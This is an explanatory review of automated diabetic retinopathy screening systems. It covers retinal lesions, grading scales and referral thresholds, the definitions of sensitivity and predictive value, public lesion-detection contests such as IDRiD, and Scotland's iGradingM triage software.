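# Automated diabetic retinopathy screening systems: which lesions they detect, which they miss, and how their accuracy is reported

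## The retinal signs, the grading scales and the measures of accuracy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It affects about 30% of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of preventable blindness among adults (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022, *Classification of diabetic retinopathy*). Many people notice nothing until a bleed or swelling threatens their sight, so eyesight tests alone cannot find the disease in time (*Present and future screening programs for diabetic retinopathy*). Health services invite people with diabetes to regular screening, where staff take colour photographs of the back of the eye, called fundus photographs, that usually cover 45 degrees. Trained graders then examine the photographs for damage. England's programme produces more than 12 million of these images a year, and up to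 three people grade each set (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*).

An automated screening system is software that reads retinal photographs and returns a result such as "refer", "do not refer" or "unreadable". Published accuracy figures for these systems vary widely, partly because researchers define "disease" differently. A sensitivity of 90% may be for detecting any red dot in the retina or only damage that needs a specialist.

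### How diabetes damages the retina, and what a photograph shows

High blood sugar weakens the walls of the capillaries, the finest vessels, so that they bulge, leak and bleed. Optometric Management's *Staging and practical management of diabetic retinopathy* explains that this weakening follows the loss of pericytes, cells that support the capillary wall. High blood sugar also makes capillaries close, leaving the retina they supplied short of oxygen. The signs tend to appear in the order given here, but they don't always. Exudates and macular oedema can advance while the rest of the retina hardly changes.

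A microaneurysm is a tiny bulge in a capillary that looks like a small, round red dot. It is usually the first visible sign of diabetic retinopathy. *Untangling Computer-Aided Diagnostic System for Screening Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that most measure between 10 and 100 microns. At that size they are only a few pixels across in a typical photograph, and a speck of pigment or a flaw in the image can be mistaken for one. Graders in England's National Health Service check a suspicious dot against an overlapping photograph and a red-free version of the image, where blood looks dark. Microaneurysms alone are not urgent, and the person returns for the next routine screening.

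Blood that escapes into the retina forms a haemorrhage. In the deeper layers the tissue confines it to compact dots and blots, while blood near the surface spreads along the nerve fibres in the shape of a flame. Dots and blots differ only in size. In 2021 the NHS set the boundary between them at the width of the smallest of the four main vein branches where it crosses the edge of the optic disc, the pale area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A small dot haemorrhage is hard to tell from a microaneurysm, and English graders now count the two together when they judge how widespread the damage is. A patient with only a few haemorrhages can wait for the next screening, but more than 20 in every quarter of the retina indicate severe disease. A dense cluster in one area may instead come from a blocked retinal vein.

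Exudates, often called hard exudates, are yellow deposits of fat and protein with sharp edges, left by leaking vessels. Far from the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, they count as early disease, but close to it they suggest macular oedema and lead to referral or closer checks. Software is known to detect false exudates. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that the inner surface of a young person's retina can reflect the camera's light brightly enough to resemble them.

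Cotton wool spots are pale patches with soft edges that mark places where capillaries have closed. Some papers call them soft exudates, although they contain no leaked fat. England grades an eye with cotton wool spots and no red lesions as having no retinopathy, but graders who find the spots must check for venous beading and IRMA.

In venous beading, a vein swells and narrows along its length like a string of beads. Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) are irregular, widened small vessels within the retina. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) considers these two signs the best predictors that an eye will grow new vessels. Both are easy to overlook, and IRMA can resemble the small detour vessels that form after a vein blockage. English graders are cautious and record IRMA only if they can see it on both the red-free image and the ordinary colour photograph, without enlarging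 the latter. A system that correctly detected fainter IRMA in an otherwise mild eye would therefore be marked as giving a false alarm against the English grade.

New vessels grow when the retina lacks oxygen. They look like fine, disorderly tangles on the optic disc or elsewhere on the retina, and they define proliferative retinopathy. They break easily, and the bleeding can fill the eye. The scar tissue that follows can detach the retina. New vessels are the most urgent finding in screening, and the NHS expects a referral within two weeks of the appointment, compared with three weeks for the less advanced referable grades.

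Macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, can accompany any of these stages and is now the most common cause of visual impairment from diabetic retinopathy. Photographs show it less directly than the other signs because a single flat image does not capture depth. Graders infer it from nearby exudates, which the AAO describes as a sign of current or previous oedema. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina's layers in cross-section, measures the swelling itself.

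### The scales, and where "referable" begins

Most modern scales descend from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), an American trial whose investigators published their severity scale in 1991. ETDRS graders compare photographs of seven fields of each eye with standard photographs, judge each kind of lesion separately and assign the eye one of 14 levels between 10 and 85. The numbers are labels for stages, so level 40 would not be twice as bad as level 20. The scale has authority because the investigators followed 3,711 untreated eyes and showed that an eye's level predicted whether it would develop proliferative disease.

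Few clinics have time to use the detailed Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale. In 2002 a workshop at an ophthalmology congress in Sydney condensed its levels into the five-step International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which most clinicians now use. England has its own system, which grades retinopathy from R0 to R3 and maculopathy (disease in the central retina) as M0 if absent or M1 if present.

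Each study or regulator then chooses a threshold on a scale and counts every grade at or above it as positive. The target condition in US clearances is "more-than-mild" retinopathy, which Abràmoff and colleagues defined as ETDRS level 35 or higher, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. England refers patients graded R2, R3 or M1. The table shows the scales side by side, using conversions from Yang and colleagues, Rudnicka and colleagues, and the NHS.

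| Typical signs | International scale | ETDRS level | English grade | More-than-mild (US)? | Referable in England? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No apparent retinopathy | 10 to 15 | R0 | No | No |
| Microaneurysms only | Mild | 20 | R1 | No | No |
| Some haemorrhages, exudates or cotton wool spots as well | Moderate | 35 | R1 | Yes: begins here | No |
| Many blot haemorrhages, limited IRMA, or venous beading in one quarter | Moderate | 43 to 47 | R2, lower risk | Yes | Yes: begins here |
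| More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quarters, beading in two, or prominent IRMA in one | Severe | 53 | R2, higher risk | Yes | Yes |
| New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | Proliferative | 60 to 85 | R3 | Yes | Yes |
| Swelling of the central retina, or exudates near the fovea as a sign of it | Macular oedema, graded separately | Graded separately | M1 | Yes, at any level | Yes, at any R grade |

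The American and English definitions differ in the row for level 35. A person with a few haemorrhages and a healthy macula is a positive case in an American trial but a negative one in England. If a system built for the American definition correctly flags that person, the result may still be counted as a false positive in an English test.

Either referral threshold is defensible. In the ETDRS figures that the NHS reproduces, an eye at about level 35 has a 6.2% chance of developing proliferative disease within a year, compared with 11.3% around level 43 and 20.7% around level 47. Even the 6.2% risk seems high enough to justify closer follow-up, and the ETDRS schedule calls for another examination within four to six months. England considers a routine repeat photograph sufficient, which spares its hospitals many visits. The risk figures are also decades old, and the risk may be lower with current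 diabetes care.

On the international scale, mild retinopathy means microaneurysms only, as Cleland (2023) sets out in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*. One small haemorrhage is therefore enough to make the eye moderate, which meets the American threshold of more-than-mild retinopathy. That threshold thus depends on distinguishing microaneurysms from small haemorrhages, the two red lesions that look most alike. Clinical writing does not always follow this definition, and Optometric Management allows a haemorrhage within mild disease.

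"Referable" is a looser term than "more-than-mild". *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), which described Google's system, used it for moderate or worse retinopathy or suspected macular oedema. This puts the threshold at level 35, the same as the American threshold and lower than the English one. The paper counted any hard exudate within one disc diameter of the macula as suspected oedema. English graders also assign M1 to larger groups of exudates elsewhere in the macula, and may assign it when eyesight is poor and red lesions lie close to the fovea.

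Scotland's grades use the same letters as England's but have different meanings. In *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025), R3 covers IRMA, venous beading and widespread blot haemorrhages and leads to a routine referral, so it corresponds roughly to English R2. Proliferative disease is R4. A Scottish M1 means exudates at a moderate distance from the fovea and leads to a repeat photograph in 12 months, whereas an English M1 leads to referral.

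England's current definitions, which the NHS updated in December 2025, now split R2 in two. Patients with higher-risk R2 go to a hospital, while those with lower-risk R2 go first to a surveillance clinic for more photographs. Studies of older English images use a single R2 grade, and their "referable" category covers both groups.

### From the camera to the result

Screening programmes in the UK photograph the retina in different ways. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), England, Wales and Northern Ireland use drops to widen the pupils, then take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc. Scotland takes one photograph of each eye, centred on the macula, and uses drops only if small pupils spoil the picture. More photographs cover more retina, and wide pupils let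 in more light, so the same software can receive quite different images in Edinburgh and in London.

IDx-DR was the first automated diabetic retinopathy screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. In its trial, the operators were primary care staff who had never photographed an eye and who received four hours of training. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, normally without pupil-widening drops, and submits all four. Within seconds, a quality algorithm checks whether they show the right part of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with drops and has up to three more. Once the photographs pass the quality check, the diagnostic algorithm reports whether it detected more-than-mild retinopathy. If every attempt fails, the result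 is "insufficient image quality". Researchers must then decide whether to count these people as positives or exclude them, and their choice changes the accuracy figures.

Screening systems usually derive a yes-or-no answer from a numerical score. Google's system computes a score between 0 and 1 for each image, roughly the probability that the image shows referable disease. Its developers then choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system reports disease. Gulshan and colleagues published results for the same software at two thresholds on the same set of American photographs. The stricter threshold gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%. The more lenient one raised sensitivity to 97.5% and lowered specificity to 93.4%, so the system missed fewer diseased images but flagged more healthy ones. Other developers fix a single threshold in advance, as IDx-DR's did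 before its trial.

### Detecting lesions or learning the grade

Human graders in England use a form to mark each sign they see, and a program applies rules that turn the marks into a grade. Some screening systems automate this procedure. IDx-DR has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, among other lesions, and its developers trained most of them on a set of more than a million small image patches. A further algorithm combines the detectors' findings into one answer. The developers trained this algorithm on examples too, rather than giving it written rules.

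Google's developers trained their network on grades for whole photographs, without anyone outlining or counting the lesions. They collected 128,175 photographs and had each one graded three to seven times by doctors from a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. During training, the network computes a grade for a photograph, and the training program compares it with the doctors' grade and slightly adjusts the network's 22 million parameters to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. Gulshan and colleagues think the network probably learns to recognise haemorrhages and microaneurysms in the process, but the method does not require it to.

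Abràmoff and colleagues favour lesion detectors because, they argue, small disturbances in an image affect them less, and the signs of retinopathy look the same in every ethnic group, which should limit bias. The argument is reasonable but comes from an interested party, since the company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial and employed at least one of its investigators. The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by race, but with only 198 diseased participants in the main analysis, it could have missed a modest one. Lesion detectors also find only the lesions they were built to find, whereas whole-image learning can use any pattern in the photograph, including ones unrelated to disease.

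To find out which lesions a system misses, an evaluator can check a lesion detector's output spot by spot, but a whole-image system gives only a grade to check. Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, observe that deep-learning models mostly report a severity grade, and that their heat maps explain the grade rather than individual lesions. A correct referral also does not prove that the system found the most serious sign. Venous beading from diabetes does not occur without blot haemorrhages or IRMA, according to the NHS, so a system that cannot detect beading could still refer most eyes that have it.

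### Sorting for human graders, or deciding alone

One job a screening system can do is sort photographs for human graders. In Scotland, according to Retinal Physician, software has read the photographs first since 2011 and passes on every set that shows any sign of retinopathy or contains unreadable images. The UK National Screening Committee has been considering a similar proposal for England, in which software would replace the first human grader. People would still check everything the software flagged or could not read, and a random 10% of what it cleared.

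IDx-DR interprets the photographs without a clinician and gives the clinic a result during the visit. People with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist. Retinal Physician lists three systems with FDA clearance: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

False alarms do less harm when the software only sorts, because each one takes up just a few minutes of a grader's time, so a programme can set a low threshold and accept many of them. When the software decides alone, each false alarm leads to an unnecessary specialist appointment, although not to unnecessary treatment, because the specialist examines the eye first. In either arrangement, a person whom the software wrongly clears will probably not be checked again until the next screening, since the 10% sample would catch only about one such error in ten.

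### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have the target condition. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those who do not.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
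| System clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system flags 180 people, and half of them are healthy. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. This is much lower than "90% accurate" suggests because healthy people outnumber diseased people nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the healthy produces as many flags as correctly flagging 90% of the diseased. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are free of the condition, is 810 out of 820, or 98.8%.

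Sensitivity and specificity describe how the system treats each group. Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the share of people screened who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 300 of the 1,000 people had the condition, the same system would flag 270 of them and 70 people without it, and its positive predictive value would rise to 79%. The same software's positive results will therefore be correct more often in a clinic whose patients have poorly controlled diabetes than in a national screening programme.

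The English programme considers human graders adequate if their sensitivity for referable disease is above 85% and their specificity is above 80%. Many papers also report the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not show how the system performs at the threshold a clinic uses. The precision of accuracy estimates also depends on sample size. In a study with 100 diseased people, an observed sensitivity of 90% is compatible with a true value between about 82% and 95%. Papers print this range beside the figure as the 95% confidence interval.

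Measuring accuracy also requires a reference standard, which is a judgement of who really has the condition. People usually make this judgement by reading images. Rudnicka and colleagues used the final grade from the English programme's own graders. Gulshan and colleagues used the majority view of seven or eight ophthalmologists who read the same photographs as the software. In the IDx-DR trial, a specialist reading centre graded separate, wider photographs and OCT scans. This was a harder test because those images can reveal disease that does not appear in the photographs the software read.

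Studies may measure accuracy per person, per eye, per image or per lesion, and these figures are not interchangeable. For example, if a detector has a 50% chance of finding each microaneurysm, its sensitivity per lesion is only 50%. But in an eye with five microaneurysms, if the detections are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one, which is enough to report that the eye has retinopathy.

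## Finding single lesions: the public test sets

Because most screening systems return only one result per person, evidence on single lesions comes mainly from research software tested on public collections of fundus photographs. Experts mark the lesions in each collection by hand, and a scoring program compares a detector's marks with theirs. Two contests became models for this kind of testing. The Retinopathy Online Challenge covered only microaneurysms, and a 2018 contest on the Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD) covered four kinds of lesion. The winning detectors are out of date, but researchers still use the contests' photographs and scoring methods.

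### The Retinopathy Online Challenge

Before 2008, developers of microaneurysm detectors used their own photographs and their own measures, so nobody could compare the results. *Retinopathy Online Challenge* (Niemeijer, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2010) reports the first contest to give every team the same material. The organisers took 100 photographs from a screening programme's archive of 150,000, choosing only ones in which the programme's ophthalmologists had noted microaneurysms. Half were for training and half for the test. The photographs came from three camera models and were taken without widening the pupils. When several entrants complained about noise and compression flaws, the organisers replied that this was the programme's normal quality.

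Four retinal experts at the University of Iowa marked the centre of every microaneurysm, and also marked "irrelevant" objects, such as haemorrhages and pigment spots, that software might mistake for one. In the training photographs, a dot counted as a microaneurysm if at least one expert called it one. For the test, the organisers randomly picked one expert as the human competitor, and a dot counted only if at least two of the other three called it a microaneurysm. Of the 1,614 objects marked in the test photographs, only 343 met that standard. The rest included dots that a single expert had called microaneurysms.

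A detector attaches a likelihood to each dot it reports, so its sensitivity depends on the likelihood threshold used. The organisers therefore plotted sensitivity, here the share of the 343 microaneurysms found, against the average number of false positives per photograph. They could not use specificity because there is no natural way to count the places without a microaneurysm. The final score is the average sensitivity at seven false-positive rates, ranging from one per eight photographs to eight per photograph. Detectors were not penalised for marking irrelevant objects, such as haemorrhages, as microaneurysms.

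Twenty-six groups downloaded the photographs, but the published comparison covers only five detectors. The winner, from a French team, searched for small round blurs of several sizes. It fell short of the human expert, who made 1.08 false marks per photograph. But even the expert found fewer than 20% of the 92 microaneurysms classed as subtle.

Later teams continued to use these photographs, and *Microaneurysm detection in fundus images using a two-step convolutional neural network* lists several of their results. At one false positive per photograph, the two-step network found 55% of microaneurysms and an earlier method by Dashtbozorg found 48%. At one false positive per eight photographs, the network found 5% and Dashtbozorg's method found 44%. Averaged over the seven rates, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.47.

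The strict end of that range matters more for screening. If false dots fell at random at a rate of one per photograph, only about 2% of healthy people with four photographs each would have no false dots. At a rate of one per eight photographs, about 61% would have none.

### A classical detector, step by step

One of the five entrants, the Waikato Microaneurysm Detector from New Zealand, shows how most software of that period worked.

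1. The program keeps only the green channel of the colour photograph, where blood looks darkest against the retina.
2. It replaces each pixel with the median of a wide area around it, which wipes out small objects and leaves only the background. Subtracting this background from the original corrects for uneven lighting. A much smaller median filter then removes speckle.
3. It tests whether a short line fits inside each dark shape at any of several angles. A vessel is long enough to hold the line, and a microaneurysm is not. The program deletes the vessels.
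4. It passes a filter shaped like a typical microaneurysm over what remains. Places that match well enough become candidates.
5. It spreads outward from each candidate over similar pixels to find the edge, then measures the object's colour, brightness and shape.
6. A classifier trained on examples converts those measurements into a likelihood that the candidate is a microaneurysm.

The classifier can only accept or reject candidates, so it cannot recover a microaneurysm that the candidate search missed. According to *An Ensemble-based System for Microaneurysm Detection and Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2014), the low sensitivity of such detectors originates in this search. Two of the five entrants did much worse on microaneurysms close to a vessel, and Niemeijer and colleagues suspect that their software marked too much of the image as vessel and deleted nearby microaneurysms along with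 the vessels.

### IDRiD: outlining four kinds of lesion

An eye clinic in Nanded, India, took the 516 IDRiD photographs between 2009 and 2017, using one type of camera and with the patients' pupils widened. Only 81 have outlined lesions. A master's student outlined the microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates (cotton wool spots), and two retinal specialists reviewed the outlines until they agreed, as Porwal, Pachade and colleagues (2018) explain in *Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD)*.

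*IDRiD*, the contest paper by Porwal, Pachade and colleagues (2020), describes a split of 54 photographs for training and 27 for testing. Only 14 of the test photographs contained soft exudates. The collection leaves out ungradable photographs and those on which the annotators substantially disagreed, so its photographs are cleaner than those a screening programme receives, and probably easier to analyse.

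Entrants had to give every pixel a probability of belonging to each type of lesion, a task called segmentation. The organisers scored entries by the area under the precision-recall curve, which they plotted from precision and recall at 33 probability thresholds. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the pixels marked by the network that the experts also marked. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the experts' lesion pixels that the network marked.

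The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter score than one that uses specificity. An IDRiD photograph has about 12 million pixels. If microaneurysms cover 10,000 of them and a network marks all 10,000 plus another 10,000 that are healthy, its specificity is 99.9% but its precision is only 50%. A perfect network scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the fraction of the photograph that the lesion covers. For microaneurysms that fraction is close to zero, so a score of 0.5 is far better than chance.

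Most of the leading teams used some form of U-Net, a network with two halves. The first half uses layers of small filters to pick out edges, colours and textures, and repeatedly shrinks the result so that later filters cover a wider area of the image. The second half enlarges the result in steps back towards full size. Because shrinking blurs the exact position of small objects, each step also merges in the detailed layer of the same size from the first half. The output is a map of the probability that each pixel belongs to a lesion.

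The South Korean company VUNO won the haemorrhage and soft exudate tasks with a modified U-Net. It shrank the image six times for haemorrhages and hard exudates but only twice for microaneurysms, which would otherwise have vanished. It also made missed lesion pixels count for more during training, because healthy pixels vastly outnumber lesion pixels and a network can reach a low average error by marking nothing.

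The Chinese company iFLYTEK won the microaneurysm task with three networks run in sequence. The first proposed regions, the second removed false positives and the third redrew the outlines of the remaining regions. The Waikato detector has the same first two steps but uses hand-designed filters instead of learned ones.

### Scores since 2018

IDRiD Grand Challenge's *First Results and Analysis* gives every team's score, so mid-ranked teams can be compared with the winners. The table also shows two later results. *SEFCA-Net* presents a new network and reruns several others on IDRiD under the same settings, including Swin-B, a general-purpose image network. *Multi-Resolution Feature Stem for Diabetic Retinopathy lesion segmentation* (Dutta and Jeong, 2026) uses DDR, a larger collection with lesions outlined in 757 photographs. All figures are areas under the precision-recall curve.

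| Lesion | IDRiD 2018, best team | IDRiD 2018, median team | IDRiD, Swin-B in *SEFCA-Net* | DDR, Dutta and Jeong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exudates | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Soft exudates | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Progress on IDRiD has been modest. SEFCA-Net averaged 0.697 over the four lesions, with Swin-B a fraction of a point behind. The best 2018 results for each lesion average 0.692. Part of the gain is convenience, because one network now handles all four lesions. *DDFU-Net* notes that the leading 2018 teams trained a separate network for each lesion type.

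Microaneurysm scores show no clear gain. The highest in SEFCA-Net's comparison is 0.47, slightly below iFLYTEK's 0.50. With 27 test photographs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

DDR is a harder test set. *Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (2026) cites a network called RTNet that scored 0.90 for hard exudates on IDRiD and 0.12 for microaneurysms on DDR. In *Seeing the Small* (November 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues reached 0.235 for DDR microaneurysms with a network designed for small, irregular lesions. The best of the ten other networks they retrained reached 0.167. They rotated the photographs through five rounds of training and testing instead of using DDR's official split, which they suspect lets networks rely on shortcuts. They warn that their figures therefore cannot be compared with those of other studies, which include the figures in the DDR column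 above.

Scores also vary within a single collection. A standard network that Dutta and Jeong trained scored 0.37 for microaneurysms on DDR's 149 validation photographs and 0.17 on its 225 test photographs. Its score for soft exudates fell from 0.68 to 0.08. Some drop is normal, because developers tune their networks on the validation set, but a drop this large suggests that the two sets of photographs differ. The second decimal place of a lesion score from one small test set is therefore not very reliable, and the first may not be either.

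### Why microaneurysms score worst

Size is the most obvious reason. The optic disc is about 517 pixels across in an IDRiD photograph, so if it is 1.5 millimetres wide, a 50-micron microaneurysm spans about 17 pixels. Developers often shrink photographs to about 1,000 pixels across to save memory, which reduces the microaneurysm to about four pixels. When Dutta and Jeong increased the input's width and height from 512 to 1,024 pixels, the average overlap between a standard U-Net's marks and the experts' outlines more than doubled. More detail did not help with every lesion, though. Their own design, which analyses the photograph at three sizes at once, did better than the standard network on microaneurysms but worse on haemorrhages.

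Pixel-by-pixel scoring also penalises outline errors more heavily on small lesions. If a network draws a round dot four pixels wide with an extra pixel on every side, the true lesion fills only 44% of the marked area, compared with 91% for the same error around a haemorrhage 40 pixels wide. Part of the low score for microaneurysms therefore comes from inaccurate outlines around dots that the network did find.

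*Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) found the same order, with exudates overlapping best with the experts' marks and microaneurysms worst, and attributes it to contrast as well as size. Exudates are bright yellow and stand out from the retina, while microaneurysms are faint red dots on a red background that varies with the person's pigmentation, pupil size and any cataract.

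Many harmless things look like microaneurysms, which appear as small dots. Vessel crossings can form dark spots, and a detector that removes vessels imperfectly leaves short fragments. Pigment spots and dust on the lens also cause false positives. In IDRiD, Porwal and colleagues found that image noise was the most common cause of false positives for both microaneurysms and haemorrhages.

Dot haemorrhages are the hardest lesions to distinguish from microaneurysms. Alghamdi and colleagues trained a network on an easier task than finding single lesions, which was to decide whether a photograph contains any microaneurysms. It reached an area under the curve of 0.96 on e-ophtha, a small French collection, but only 0.584 on DDR, where 0.5 is chance. Nearly all the DDR photographs without microaneurysms contain haemorrhages, many of them just as small. Even the experts' own outlines did not separate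 the photographs with microaneurysms from those without (0.491). Ophthalmologists cannot reliably tell the two lesions apart on a colour photograph. Fluorescein angiography can distinguish them because the dye fills microaneurysms, but it requires an injection.

Inconsistent expert labels limit the score any detector can reach. If experts label the same kind of dot as a microaneurysm in one photograph and a haemorrhage in the next, a network cannot match both labels. The Retinopathy Online Challenge partly avoided this problem by ignoring marks on haemorrhages, which IDRiD and DDR count as errors.

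### The vessel signs: IRMA, venous beading and new vessels

Neither contest tested detection of IRMA, venous beading or new vessels, the signs that mark the most dangerous stages. The outlines in IDRiD and DDR cover only microaneurysms, haemorrhages and the two kinds of exudate, and older collections cover no more. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) criticises several of the older collections as too small or too uniform and uses a set of about 1,500 photographs instead, but for the same four lesions. The high contest scores for exudates therefore do not show how well a system detects signs of the most dangerous stages.

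These signs are likely to be hard to detect because they are changes in vessels, so software has to separate abnormal vessels from normal ones. *The Reading of Components of Diabetic Retinopathy* lists the resemblance between disease signs and normal anatomy among the main obstacles to automated reading. A detector like Waikato's would probably delete many new vessels along with the healthy ones in its third step.

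IDRiD's separate grading task gives some indirect evidence, though the numbers are small. The winning network graded 103 photographs on the international scale. It correctly graded 13 of the 19 with severe disease and 11 of the 13 with proliferative disease, but called two of the severe cases and one of the proliferative cases free of retinopathy. Porwal and colleagues concluded that better grading would require attention to IRMA and venous beading.

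### Many missed lesions, one correct grade

A system that misses many lesions can still screen well, because most diseased eyes have several. Niemeijer and colleagues tested this by rescoring their contest on whether each photograph contained a microaneurysm. The human expert, who had missed most of the subtle dots, reached an area under the curve of 0.96. The winning detector dropped to third place, though the top three were very close. Under this scoring, finding an extra dot in an obviously diseased eye doesn't raise the score, but one confident false mark in a photograph without microaneurysms can lower it substantially. Only ten of the test photographs had no microaneurysms, so the 0.96 is a rough figure.

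*HierarchiRetina* (October 2026) shows the same gap on a larger scale. Its microaneurysm network's marks overlapped poorly with the experts' outlines, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Yet each lesion network found its lesion in 97% to 100% of the test photographs. These detection rates make the system look better than it is, because every test photograph contained the lesion in question, and a network that marked something in every photograph would have scored 100%.

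Results for the system's first stage, which decides which photographs need further analysis, are more informative. It passed on 97.8% of the photographs with severe or proliferative disease. It stopped 2,459 photographs that showed retinopathy, of which 97% had mild or moderate disease and several dozen had serious disease.

Having many lesions makes an eye harder to miss only if detecting any one of them is enough for the right result. Scotland's national system can rely on detecting microaneurysms for this reason. An eye with only one or two faint dots is easier to miss, and having many lesions does not help when the result depends on a particular one. Under the American definition, for example, a network that mistakes an eye's only haemorrhage for a microaneurysm can clear a person who should see a specialist. Similarly, a small tuft of new vessels may be the only sign that an eye needs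 urgent treatment rather than a routine referral.

### What heat maps reveal

When a network gives only a grade, developers often publish a heat map, which colours the photograph according to how strongly each region influenced the result. These maps often highlight diseased areas. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts whether retinopathy will worsen, and its maps highlighted microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. This is useful evidence that a network is not relying on, say, the black border of the photograph.

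A map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's decision, but not how the network classified what was there. In Alghamdi and colleagues' tests on DDR, the network's attention fell on the microaneurysms about as precisely as it did in another collection, with a location score of 0.952 out of 1, but its decisions about whether microaneurysms were present were little better than guesses. A doctor looking at the map would have seen the correct dots highlighted, with no warning that the network could not distinguish them from haemorrhages.

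Lesions that the heat map leaves uncoloured are just as ambiguous. The network may have missed them, or other lesions may have been enough to determine the grade. A heat map therefore cannot show how many lesions the network missed. Counting those still requires experts to mark the lesions in the photographs.

Attention maps also do not reliably help the people who read them. In one study that Ansari and colleagues review, ophthalmologists found more disease with a system's assistance. Adding attention maps and confidence levels raised their sensitivity but lowered their specificity, and their performance varied more.

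## Scotland: a grader built on microaneurysms

Scotland's national screening programme began in 2003 (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*), and software called iGradingM now does the first reading. It looks only for small red dots that may be microaneurysms or dot haemorrhages, and passes patients to human graders only if their photographs show such a dot or are unreadable. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) dates the software's introduction to 2011. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* gives 2012 and reports that the software clears about 40% of patients.

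### How iGradingM sorts patients

Researchers in Aberdeen developed the software to take over the first stage of grading from people. In the Grampian region, screening staff first checked only whether the photographs were readable and showed any retinopathy, and more experienced graders then assessed the patients whom the staff passed on. About 60% of patients had no retinopathy, so staff spent much of their time on healthy eyes.

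The software first checks image quality. It finds the large vessels that arch above and below the macula, then the optic disc where the arches meet, then the fovea, a dark area at a fixed distance from the disc. These landmarks show whether the camera was pointing the right way. The software judges sharpness by measuring the length of the small vessels visible around the fovea. If either eye has no adequate photograph, a human grader reviews the patient's images.

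Like the Waikato detector, the software searches for dots with a filter that proposes candidates and a classifier that accepts or rejects them. Dirt inside a camera leaves a mark at the same place in every photograph, so the developers later made the software ignore dots that recur at one spot in pictures from the same camera.

Sources disagree about what to call this design. Macdonald and colleagues describe it as rules-based, meaning that people wrote the classification rules by hand. The UK National Screening Committee calls it machine learning. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (*Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, 2024) identify it as a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes.

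The technical papers show that the grader combines hand-designed and learned parts. People designed the filters and chose which features of each dot to measure, such as area and contrast. The classifier learned from examples, though the version that Scotland audited before adoption was trained on only 35 photographs, containing 198 marked dots. The final step is a written rule that sends on anyone with a dot or an inadequate photograph.

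### Tests before the national launch

*The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Philip, Fleming and colleagues, 2007) tested the software on 14,406 photographs of 6,722 consecutive Grampian patients. A research fellow graded all the photographs to provide the reference standard. The study also included the original first readings by three screening staff, so it could compare staff and software on the same patients.

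The software caught 90.5% of the patients who had any retinopathy or ungradable photographs, and the staff caught 86.5%. But the software's specificity was 67.4%, compared with 95.3% for the staff. The researchers had chosen an operating threshold to make the software more sensitive than the staff.

Philip and colleagues calculated that the software would cut the number of human gradings by 60%. People had made 9,267 gradings, because every patient had a first reading and 2,545 had a second. With the software, 3,652 patients would have needed one human reading each. The share of patients spared human grading was smaller, at 45.7%. The saving in gradings is probably also smaller in the pathway that the UK National Screening Committee describes, where a first-level human grader reads what the software flags and passes abnormal cases to a second.

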